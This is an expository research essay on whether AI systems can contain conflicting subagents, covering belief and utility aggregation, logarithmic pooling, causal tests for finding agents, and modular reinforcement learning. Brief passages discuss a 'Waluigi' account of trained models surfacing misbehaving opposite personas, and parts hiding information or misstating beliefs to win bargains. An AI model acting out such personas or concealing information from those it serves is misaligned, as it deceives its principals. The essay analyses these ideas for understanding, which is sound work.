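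From the outside, such a system's values seem to depend on evidence. Critch showed that it acts like one agent that believes in a fictitious coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is the right one to pursue, and if it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. The shifting weights are the agent's updated beliefs about the coin. So we can still describe the system as a single expected-utility maximiser, but only if we assume it believes that how the world works is linked to what is worth wanting.

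This also affects the contracts by which a veto committee might turn itself into one agent. The argument that it could do so assumed that the members agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, the contract they both want to sign is a bet, and the resulting system has no fixed trade-off between their goals.

Mongin would call the bet over the cake spurious, since Alice and Bob accept it for incompatible reasons. Critch would say that they give up a gain if they turn it down. If the parts can bargain over the policy and refuse to take part, Critch's result is a better guide to what they will agree on. But a designer who is free to choose the policy doesn't have to honour an agreement that the parts reached only because their beliefs differ.

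Even where the theorem applies, the players still have to bargain over the starting weights, because ignoring one player completely is also Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add that the players must remain willing to uphold their contract after the bets are settled. The player who lost the bets has a reason to want a new contract.

### Ignorance and lasting disagreement

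Critch assumed that the players know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree. The household assistant as first described doesn't meet this condition. The guardian is bad at predicting messages about appointments because it can't read the calendar. If it knew that the planner could, it would ask to see the calendar or defer to the planner's forecasts rather than bet its influence over the grandfather's health on those messages.

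Whether information would end a disagreement depends on what caused it. Two parts may start with the same prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) and then see different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Other parts start with different priors. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that differences in belief need not come from differences in information. For example, the planner and the guardian may both have read every file and have no information left to share, but still disagree because the planner initially believed that heart patients usually cope well with altitude and the guardian believed that they don't. More evidence may eventually bring them to agree, and Critch's rule covers the decisions they have to make before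 then.

Combining the parts' opinions can give a wrong answer that sharing their information would correct. Mongin shows this with an urn of ten white balls and ninety black ones. Two parts each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A part that drew white estimates 0.1, because the total is even only if the other part also drew white. A part that drew black estimates 0.9. If both estimate 0.1, any average of their estimates is 0.1. But both must have drawn white, so the total is two and the true probability is 1. An arbitration rule that uses only the parts' scores can therefore be wrong even when the parts agree. If the parts learn each other's estimates, each can work out what the other drew and change its own estimate to 1.

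Some agreements remain spurious even when the parts accept the same range of probabilities. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians regard every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 as plausible. Each finds a reform acceptable somewhere in that range, but at different probabilities. Throughout the range, the reform gives them a lower average utility than the status quo.

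Conflicting goals can also stop parts from sharing what they know. Two departments with the same aim lose nothing by merging their files, but a planner that wants the mountain week has a reason to keep quiet about a bad weather report. Critch suggested that one player might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, and warned that players may misstate their beliefs if doing so gets them a better deal. So if two parts still disagree after they have had a chance to communicate, they may have different priors, or one of them may be hiding information.

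### Pooling agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) instead models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens in a text. The distribution represents both what the agent predicts and what it wants. This idea comes from active inference, a theory in which agents predict the observations they prefer and act to bring them about. An agent's welfare from an outcome is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, so outcomes the agent considers more likely are better for it.

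Agents with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_n$ and weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one can form a group in two standard ways, linear and logarithmic pooling:

$$P^{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i\beta_iP_i(o),\qquad P^{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_iP_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The linear pool averages the probabilities. The logarithmic pool multiplies them, with the weights as exponents, and $Z$ rescales the results so they sum to one. Adding up the agents' weighted log scores and applying softmax gives exactly the logarithmic pool. This suits language models, which also apply softmax to a sum of contributions.

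A separate argument supports the logarithmic form when the distributions represent only beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) considers two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel, who then learn that one of them does not have a superior weapon. Before the news, a group that averages their probabilities and their utilities opposes the duel. If the group then updates its averaged probabilities by Bayes' rule, the duel has an expected utility of 0.08 and the group favours it. If the group instead averages the gentlemen's updated probabilities, the expected utility is −0.19 and it stays opposed. Geometric (logarithmic) pooling gives about 0.01 whether updating comes before or after pooling. Dietrich proved that, under mild conditions, a group can be fully rational in this sense only if it pools beliefs geometrically and adds utilities.

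Lee and colleagues ask when every agent would be better off in the pool. They measure this by the welfare gap:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The gap is positive if outcomes drawn from the pool suit agent $i$ better than outcomes drawn from its own distribution. For example, suppose two agents have distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) and equal weights. The square roots of 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.6 are about 0.566 and 0.346, and dividing each by their sum gives a pool of about (0.62, 0.38). The first agent's expected log score falls from −0.50 to −0.75, and the second agent's score also falls.

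| Agents | Logarithmic pool | First agent's gap | Second agent's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.62, 0.38) | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.01, 0.09) | (0.94, 0.03, 0.03) | +0.04 | +0.04 |

When there are two outcomes, two agents that assign them different probabilities can never both gain. An agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the agent does. The pool's probability for each outcome always lies between the two agents' probabilities. If the agents have different favourites, both lose. If they share a favourite, the less confident agent gains and the more confident one loses.

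With three outcomes, both agents can gain. The agents in the second row share a favourite, and each has a second choice that the other thinks very unlikely. Logarithmic pooling lowers the probability of any outcome that either agent considers rare and shifts that probability to the shared favourite. Linear pooling of the same agents gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and both lose about 0.09. Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking one agent at random to be dictator.

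Even with logarithmic pooling, for some sets of agents no choice of weights benefits every member. An agent that gains from joining a group may also contain a subagent that loses.

Another of their theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of two, ten or a thousand different distributions. So every language model's output can be decomposed into "subagents" in this sense, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them.

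### The Waluigi theorem

After developers train a language model to behave well, users sometimes find it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. Researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which the well-behaved character and its opposite are both components of a logarithmic pool.

They describe each component by how much more or less than average it favours each outcome:

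$$v_i(o)=\log P_i(o)-\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]$$

The inner product $\langle v_i,v_j\rangle_P$ multiplies two such profiles outcome by outcome and averages the results under the pool $P$. Two components are anti-aligned if their inner product is negative. Changing the weights by small amounts $\Delta\beta_i$ shifts the pool's log-probabilities by approximately $\sum_i\Delta\beta_i\,v_i$.

Training now raises Luigi's weight by $\delta$ but allows the pool's log-probabilities to move by at most $\varepsilon$ overall. Developers often impose a limit like this to preserve a model's other abilities. If raising Luigi's weight would alone exceed the limit, other weight changes have to cancel the excess. Suppose Luigi's profile has length 1, $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, which leaves 0.08 to cancel. If Waluigi's inner product with Luigi is −0.5 and Waluigi does all the cancelling, its weight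 has to rise by at least 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if Waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and no aligned component loses weight. Taken literally, those conditions are incompatible with the limit on the pool's movement. The weights always sum to one, so if Luigi gains 0.1 and no aligned component loses weight, Waluigi must lose weight. The conclusion requires a neutral component, whose inner product with Luigi is exactly zero, to lose the 0.26 that Luigi and Waluigi together gain. But the paper's definition counts such a component as aligned, so the conditions forbid it to lose weight.

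The general theorem avoids this problem but is weaker, because it guarantees only that either anti-aligned components gain weight or aligned ones lose it. If Luigi replaces another polite character with nearly the same profile, the output hardly changes and Waluigi's weight can stay the same. Waluigi also isn't needed if developers let the output change as much as Luigi pushes it.

Another theorem shows that, for a given limit on how far the model may change, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it makes bad outcomes less likely than strengthening Luigi alone does. This holds to first order, meaning for small changes. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not match any identifiable persona or circuit in a trained model.

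### Are a model's predictions its preferences?

The welfare results depend on treating what an agent predicts as what it wants. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that training maximises the log-probability of text. But training holds the text fixed and changes the model's probabilities to fit it, whereas the welfare gap holds an agent's probabilities fixed and evaluates outcomes by how well they score under them. For example, a network that learns to give rain a high probability in a certain kind of story is rewarded for matching the stories, not for making rain more common.

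Under this measure, an agent can also do better when outcomes don't follow its own distribution. The agent with the distribution (0.8, 0.2) has an expected log score of −0.50 when outcomes follow that distribution, but it would score −0.22 if the first outcome were certain. Its distribution therefore doesn't describe the world it would most like to have. If the probabilities were goals in the ordinary sense, the agent would have a reason to abandon them.

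The assumption is easier to defend when the outcomes are the model's own next tokens, because the model's probabilities then determine what it does. A model that gives threats a high probability at least tends to write them, but that tendency isn't necessarily a goal. When a model completes a villain's speech, it gives threats a high probability because they fit the text, and writing them may not serve any goal of the model's.

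When a system's parts have separate files and separate aims, the larger difficulty is that a single distribution merges what a part knows with what it wants. Suppose the guardian reads the medical file and gives a relapse in the mountains a probability of 0.9. Under the log score, a relapse would be good for the guardian, and the same probability would also describe a guardian that was trying to cause one.

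## How could one tell whether a system is partitioned?

A family that gets the message "two days at the lake" can't tell whether it came from a planner and a guardian, a single model, or a table of answers written in advance. More messages don't help as long as all three would send the same ones. *Why Subagents?* represents refusals to swap as the decisions of a committee, but a single agent could also make those refusals.

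Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can objectively measure even one goal in one agent. If a mouse walks towards cheese, that doesn't show whether it wants this piece or any piece, or whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. They conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and they also doubt methods that look for goals in an AI model's internal states.

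Their point about vague goals matters less when the question is whether two parts differ. An engineer who can't state the planner's goal exactly may still find that some change in the world affects the planner's proposals but not the guardian's. But the engineer has to make the change and examine each part separately.

### Changing a fact in one part

An engineer can test for separate knowledge by changing or erasing a fact in one part and seeing whether the other still acts on the original. Suppose the engineer edits the grandfather's medical file to move his operation from February to the week of the mountain holiday. If the planner can read the file, it should reschedule the trip, because the family wants the grandfather to come. If it confirms the old dates, it probably can't read the file.

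The fact has to be relevant to both parts' goals. If the engineer had edited a blood-pressure reading, a planner that could read it but gave no weight to health would have ignored it, and it would have looked as if the planner couldn't read it.

The planner might also keep the old dates because it has its own copy of the February date. The engineer can check by asking the planner when the operation is, both before and after erasing the date from the medical file. If the planner can't answer either time, it lacks the information. If it answers only before the erasure, it was getting the date from the file. If it answers both times, it has its own copy, so the parts store the fact separately but have the same information.

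Scores can also leak information. A planner that receives a score of −8 from the guardian for every March trip can guess that something medical happens in March, so the engineer should repeat the test with the channel between the parts closed. A single network has no file to edit, so experimenters instead alter the internal vector that represents a concept.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for goals. It defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

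Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenters now move the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and let the mouse learn this over many rounds. The two chances trade places, and the mouse starts choosing left. It does the same if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four.

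The mouse therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice. To find out which it cares about for its own sake, the experimenters cut links between variables. If they hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. They also test what happens when the mouse's choice has no effect on its position. An agent then has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, so anything that still adapts isn't doing it for the result. Finally, the procedure groups each decision with the goals it serves and counts each connected group as one agent.

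To apply this to the household assistant, the engineer first gives both parts both files, so that ignorance can't explain a difference between them. The parts start with the scores they had before: 6 and −8 for the mountains, 4 and −1 for the lake, and 0 each for staying at home. The engineer then changes one consequence at a time and tells both parts. If the hotel runs a programme for heart patients, the guardian's score for the mountains might rise to 3. If the hotel's walking trails are closed, the planner's might fall to 1.

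| | Planner's first choice | Guardian's first choice | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Mountains | Home | Lake |
| Programme for heart patients | Mountains | Mountains | Mountains |
| Trails closed | Lake | Home | Lake |

Each change shifts only one part, which is good evidence that the parts pursue different goals. The family would see only the last column, which a single agent could also have produced.

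The engineer should also tell the guardian that its scores no longer affect anything. If it keeps scoring trips just as before, its scores may depend only on the medical facts, which would make it a module rather than a subagent. This check can miss a real subagent that keeps scoring out of habit.

### An actor and its critic

Many systems that learn by trial and error have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as wanting only to choose the action that the critic rates highest. The critic wants its estimates to be accurate. If it predicts $Y$ for the chosen action and the actual reward is $R$, its utility is

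$$W=-(R-Y)^2$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5 for going left and 3 for going right, so the actor goes left. The world then changes so that going left brings only 1. The critic's utility falls to −16 until it learns to predict 1 for left, and then the actor goes right. But if the experimenters hold the critic's predictions at 5 and 3, the actor keeps going left, because changes in the world can affect it only through the critic. The procedure therefore identifies two agents with different goals.

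This result corrects a mistaken conclusion about what the system is trying to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as the only agent. A standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, which is plainly wrong.

Yet Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's predictions and shows a single agent acting to get reward. They say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. The number of agents thus depends partly on the level of detail, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect, but it isn't arbitrary, since the diagram with only a critic is still wrong. For the household assistant, the engineer has to include each part's own scores among the variables, or the diagram can't show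 a second agent.

### Where the causal test fails

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram, but they assume that every agent behaves optimally and that experimenters can change any mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. Three of the gaps between these assumptions and real systems matter for partitioned systems.

A system that can't learn fails the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most trained policies the same way, since the weights no longer change. A language model is easier to test because an engineer can describe the new consequences of its actions in its context window, and it can respond without any change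 to its weights.

The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The robot and the human have different information, but the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. It would also merge an assistant's planner and guardian if they had separate files but the same goal, so finding only one agent doesn't rule out separate knowledge.

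The procedure can also overlook an agent that reaches its goal only through another agent's reaction. If the planner's score affects the holiday only because the guardian adapts to how the planner scores, the procedure may class the planner as an ordinary variable. Subagents that bargain with each other could easily be in that position. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem with two mice in one maze, where each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The computation needed to solve such cases exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

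### Degrees of goal-directedness

Parts of real systems may pursue a goal weakly or only some of the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) therefore treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, based on how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, but so might a mouse that badly wants the cheese and can't smell it because its nose is blocked.

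*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from willingness by estimating what a model can do and then measuring how much of that ability it uses when a larger task calls for it. Most of the models it evaluated, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. The same comparison would help explain why a guardian approves a dangerous trip. If the guardian ranks trips correctly when asked directly about risk, a lack of skill doesn't explain the approval.

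Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal through square mazes written out as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

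They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, and recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal as being. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help distinguish a factual error from a second goal, because a model that steps away from the goal may be moving towards where its map places the goal.

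One result from Arghal and colleagues could be read as a sign of a second goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door gone, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. These figures could come from a subagent that collects keys, or from a habit learned from the many texts and games in which keys are worth having. Arghal and colleagues treat the key only as a distraction.

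### Taking the other part away

If collecting keys is a goal of some part of the model, the model should also collect them in other tasks, even when that means giving up something else. Such persistence makes it less likely that an experimenter has mistaken a reaction to one situation for a goal. Similarly, the guardian should protect the grandfather's health when the assistant orders groceries or books a flight, not only when the word "mountain" appears.

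The engineer can also switch the planner off and let the guardian choose alone, then do the reverse. If the parts have separate goals, each should still work towards the same outcomes, though its tactics may change. For example, a planner that exaggerated its scores to outweigh the guardian has no reason to do so once the guardian is off. If the guardian's caution disappears when the planner is switched off, it probably came from the way the two interact.

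The effects of removing a component from a single network are hard to interpret. Later layers use what earlier layers add to the residual stream, so removing a component gives them input that did not occur in training, and the resulting behaviour may only reflect damage to the network. Replacing the component's output with its average is less disruptive. If the system consists of separate models, it is easier to remove one without disrupting the others.

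Some parts hold a goal only as long as the larger system assigns it to them. The AI alignment writer plex describes an agent that wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to fetch coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides on tea. If the agent manages the subprocess closely, the subprocess gives up on coffee at once. Otherwise it might keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop. To tell which kind of planner the assistant has, the engineer could change the assistant's overall instructions from holidays to saving money and check whether the planner's goal changes too.

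### What each design would show

Suppose the engineer runs all three tests on five versions of the assistant.

| Design | Operation moved to the holiday week, in the medical file only | Both parts told of a new consequence | Guardian removed, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with both files and one aim, writing under two headings | Text under both headings changes | Both recommendations shift together | There is no separate guardian to remove |
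| Separate files, one aim | Planner keeps the dates | Both parts shift together | Planner still protects health, as far as it knows the risks |
| Shared files, different aims | Planner moves the trip | One part shifts, the other doesn't | Planner keeps favouring good holidays over health |
| Separate files, different aims | Planner keeps the dates | One part shifts, the other doesn't | Planner keeps favouring good holidays over health |
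| Planner that only copies calendar entries into a form, with no access to the medical file | Planner keeps the dates | Planner doesn't respond | Planner keeps copying |

The middle three designs are partitioned, and the last is partitioned only in knowledge, because its planner has no goal. No single column distinguishes all five designs. Real results would also be less tidy, since a planner would move the trip in some runs but not in others.

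Some of that untidiness is noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. One model given the same files twice can recommend the mountains the first time and the lake the second. A single clash between two parts is therefore weak evidence, and the engineer needs many runs to see whether they differ on average. Arghal and colleagues ran their model ten times on each maze for a similar reason.

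Specialisation can be mistaken for a goal. Suppose one component of a network responds only to medical text, and without it the assistant recommends a mountain hotel for a grandfather who should avoid high altitude. This shows that the assistant needed the component to handle medical information, but not that the component had the goal of protecting him. A factual error, such as a planner's mistaken belief that the hotel is at sea level, can also look like a difference in goals until someone corrects it.

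A user can also ask one model to argue as a daring travel agent and then as a strict nurse. The two personas will disagree convincingly about the mountains, but they work from the same text and will stop disagreeing when the user withdraws the request. The case is less clear when a developer gives two copies of a model standing instructions to play these roles. Each copy may then pursue its goal in every task the assistant performs, which would make it a subagent while the instructions last. A goal that survives a change of instructions probably comes from training.

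### Is "subagent" a useful description?

Kulveit says a thing has agency if describing it in terms of beliefs and goals helps predict what it does. He takes this criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Kulveit calls an agent made of agents a superagent. A superagent needn't be powerful; a university's tea appreciation society, for example, has a little agency. He expects the first generally capable AI to be a composite in roughly the way a human mind is, and he admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a superagent from a mere collection of agents.

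Some researchers who have studied the brain think the human half of that comparison is mistaken. One, who spent a couple of decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, argues in an online discussion of subagents that human planning depends on a tightly connected set of higher brain areas that can plan only one strategy at a time. Goals compete for those areas in parallel, but they do so through learned associations with reward. Someone writing a forum comment may feel an urge to close the page because other people's replies have hurt before, and an urge to keep polishing because praise felt good. Neither urge involves a plan, even though the two can seem to be plotting against each other. On this view, a person is one agent that switches between goals. The researcher concedes that all the evidence is indirect.

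Others in the discussion were not persuaded. One thought that self-deception counted heavily against the single-agent view, because people often pursue status while barely aware of it. Another described someone who was trying to save money but wanted a pizza, and felt tempted to buy it quickly, before noticing that it would cost anything. On the composite view, the wish for pizza nearly outwitted the wish to save. On the single-agent view, the whole person did the plotting while pizza was the goal. The anecdote fits both views, so it doesn't favor either.

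The neuroscientific objection is strongest against claims of subagents in a single network, where all goals share the same machinery. It is weaker against two separately running models, which can both plan at the same time. In either kind of system, a subagent and a set of tendencies should respond differently when an engineer blocks the part's usual way of getting results. Suppose the guardian can no longer score holidays and may only write the packing list. A set of cautious tendencies might add the grandfather's pills, while a subagent skilled enough to plan might list oxygen bottles and the mountain rescue service's number to try to make the family reconsider the trip.

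## Why might an AI system come to have conflicting parts?

Developers might build a system out of conflicting parts because it learns faster or copes better than an undivided one. Training might also produce such parts unintentionally. The argument for building them deliberately draws on proofs and small experiments, whereas the argument that they could emerge by accident starts from conjectures about what training favours.

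### One purpose, conflicting circuits

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, argued from a mathematical analysis that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system serves one purpose. Natural selection that acts only on the whole animal can therefore produce internal conflict, like the antelope's between thirst and fear, instead of a single circuit that weighs the need for water against the danger of lions.

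An invented example shows how a limit on computation could have this effect. Suppose an antelope's benefit from drinking averages 6 and the danger averages 2, on the same scale. It has two circuits, and each can work out the current value of only one of these. This morning the benefit is 3 and the danger is 5, so the antelope should leave.

If both circuits have the animal's whole aim, each has to use the average as its best guess for the number it can't work out. The thirst circuit estimates the net benefit of drinking at 3 − 2 = 1, and the danger circuit estimates it at 6 − 5 = 1. Both favour drinking, which is a mistake because the true net benefit is 3 − 5 = −2. Suppose instead that the thirst circuit pushes for drinking as hard as the benefit warrants and ignores the danger, while the danger circuit pushes for leaving as hard as the danger warrants and ignores the benefit. The circuits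 now conflict, and the antelope leaves because the push to leave is stronger, 5 against 3.

The circuits with the shared aim could also get the right answer under a different arbitration rule. Their two estimates always add up to 4 more than the true net benefit, so the brain could subtract 4 from the total. Conflict is therefore only one good solution here, and Livnat and Pippenger claimed only that an optimal system can contain it. The one-sided circuits might also be only gauges of thirst and danger. They would be subagents only if they changed which action they promoted when the effects of drinking or running changed.

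Limits on computation explain why an AI system's parts might specialise more easily than why they might conflict. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) works out how best to divide a task among units that can each process a limited amount of information. The optimal solution gives each unit its own region of decisions, depending on its resources. For example, one unit of a household assistant might handle flights and another hotels, and both could have the goal of arranging the same holiday.

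### A spare adviser

Economists have reached a conclusion similar to Livnat and Pippenger's in a different way. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two ways of connecting the same three modules. In the unitary design, all three modules connect to each other and produce one response together. In the modular design, two advisory modules with no direct connection to each other each recommend an action, and the third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action.

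Harmful mutations then accumulate over the generations. Suppose three of them hit the same advisory module. All three affect behaviour in the unitary design, but in the modular design the other adviser still recommends the right action, and the third module picks it because its own reference action is still correct. Mutations that hit only the third module also do no harm, because both advisers recommend the right action and the third module has no other option to choose.

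Bisin and Iantchev proved that in a stable environment, a population with the modular design grows strictly faster in the long run than one with the unitary design. Many of its members have advisers that disagree, but almost all the members still behave alike. In an environment with small random changes, the unitary design may respond more precisely but use more energy, and the modular population still grows faster if its own design's precision is above a critical level. Internal conflict then has a benefit of its own, because a population whose members act in different ways is less likely to be wrong all at once when the environment changes and no member detects it.

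This argument supports conflicting goals less strongly than it seems to, because two advisers built for the same end can recommend different actions if one of them is damaged. The argument also depends on random damage building up, whereas the training program described earlier shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It would apply better to an AI system that has to keep working while some of its components fail.

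### Four needs in a grid world

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulation where the agents had to learn. An agent moves around a grid that contains four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent has four internal levels, such as its supplies of water and sugar, which start at 0.5 and should be at 5. At every step, each level falls by 0.004 and rises by the amount of the matching resource at the agent's new location. If the agent stays beside one resource, its other three levels run down.

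Both agents chose moves by learning Q-values. A move's Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. The undivided agent had one Q-network, a neural network that estimates these values, and received one reward for bringing its four levels closer to their targets. The modular agent had four smaller Q-networks, each rewarded for only one level. The program added the four Q-values for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

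Each design had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, and each agent learned during a single run of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues used the same discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, for both designs. They chose the value at which the undivided agent did best, so the choice didn't favour the modular design.

Agents that learn this way usually start by making random moves, since otherwise they may settle for the first strategy that brings some reward. The experimenters varied how long it took to phase these moves out, from one step to 10,000. The undivided agent did better with longer periods. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well with a one-step period as the best undivided agents did with any period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict took the place of random moves. When the water module outweighs the others,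 the agent goes to places that the sugar module would not have chosen, and the sugar module learns what is there.

At step 15,000, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the undivided agent lost control of its other three and did not clearly recover.

The published reward formula suggests a reason for this that has little to do with separate modules. Both agents' rewards were reductions in a quantity called drive. For a target of 5 and levels $h_i$, the undivided agent's drive $D$ and each module's drive $D_i$ were

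$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}(5-h_i)^4},\qquad D_i=(5-h_i)^2$$

Suppose one level is at 4 and the others are on target. Closing that gap earns a reward of 1 under either formula. If another level is then stuck at 20, it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum. Closing the same gap now lowers the undivided agent's drive only from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002, while the module responsible for the first level still receives 1.

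Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed level can't bring any reward, but under this formula it also shrinks the reward for looking after the other levels. The undivided agent may therefore have failed because it had almost no incentive left. Rewarding it for reducing the sum of the four squared gaps would show how much the separate modules contributed. The formula doesn't explain the exploration result as easily, since no level was fixed in that experiment.

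Every module also received the same inputs as the undivided agent, which were the four resources nearby and the four internal levels. The modules had separate weights, so they could learn different things from those inputs. But because they all had access to the same information, the experiment tests the effect of separate goals rather than separate knowledge. Of the four cases, the agent corresponds to the pair of drives, except that it has four drives instead of two.

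A larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), simulated agents in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their levels steady as the number of conflicting needs grew. The study attributes these advantages partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representation, meaning each module has less to learn.

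Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* reports experiments in a fast-changing simulated environment with many conflicting goals, where a controller that arranged its behaviours in a hierarchy outperformed fully parallel systems. Bryson compared two ways of organising many behaviours, so her result doesn't contradict the finding that four networks beat one. It does suggest that the gain from separate goals depends on the arbitration rule. Dulberg and colleagues used plain addition as their rule and proposed trying a learned arbiter that changes the weight of each drive as circumstances change.

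### Learning as if in sole control

Adding Q-values has a known flaw if each module learns them by Q-learning, the most common method. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied systems in which each subagent has its own reward and learns its own Q-values, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The value of an action depends on what the system does next, and Q-learning assumes that the learner will next take whichever action it rates highest. That assumption is false for a subagent, because the arbitrator may pick an action that another subagent rates higher.

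Suppose the household assistant can either book a lakeside cottage today or wait. If it waits, someone else will take the cottage, and the assistant will later have to choose between a trip to the mountains and staying at home. The parts value the outcomes as follows.

| | Planner | Guardian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the cottage | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wait, then go to the mountains | 10 | 0 | 10 |
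| Wait, then stay at home | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the planner and the guardian each learned as if it were in sole control, the planner would value waiting at 10, because it would later choose the mountains. The guardian would value waiting at 9, because it would later choose to stay at home. The arbitrator adds these to get 19, which is more than the 12 for the cottage, so it waits. When the later choice comes, it compares 10 for the mountains with 9 for staying at home and sends the family to the mountains. The family ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 12 it would have had from the cottage.

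The parts' agreement to wait is spurious, like their agreement on the mountain tour, but this time because each part is wrong about how much control it will have.

The error always makes the future look too good or leaves it unchanged, because the parts' separate maxima can't add up to less than the best joint outcome:

$$\max_a\sum_i Q_i(a)\;\le\;\sum_i\max_a Q_i(a)$$

After waiting, the left side is 10 and the right side is 19. The two sides are equal only if all the parts share a favourite action, so this inflation appears exactly when the parts conflict.

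Russell and Zimdars's remedy is for each subagent to learn from what the whole system does. A method called Sarsa does this by using the value of the next action actually taken. After a reward $r_i$, and with a discount factor $\gamma$, the two methods move subagent $i$'s estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

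where $s'$ is the situation in which the system finds itself next. Suppose the guardian starts by valuing waiting at 9, later rewards count in full, and each experience moves the estimate halfway to its target. Under Q-learning the target is 9, so the estimate never changes. Under Sarsa the target is 0, because the assistant goes to the mountains whenever it has waited. The guardian's estimate falls to 4.5, then 2.25, then 1.125, and the total for waiting falls to 14.5, 12.25 and 11.125. After the third disappointing wait, the assistant books the cottage.

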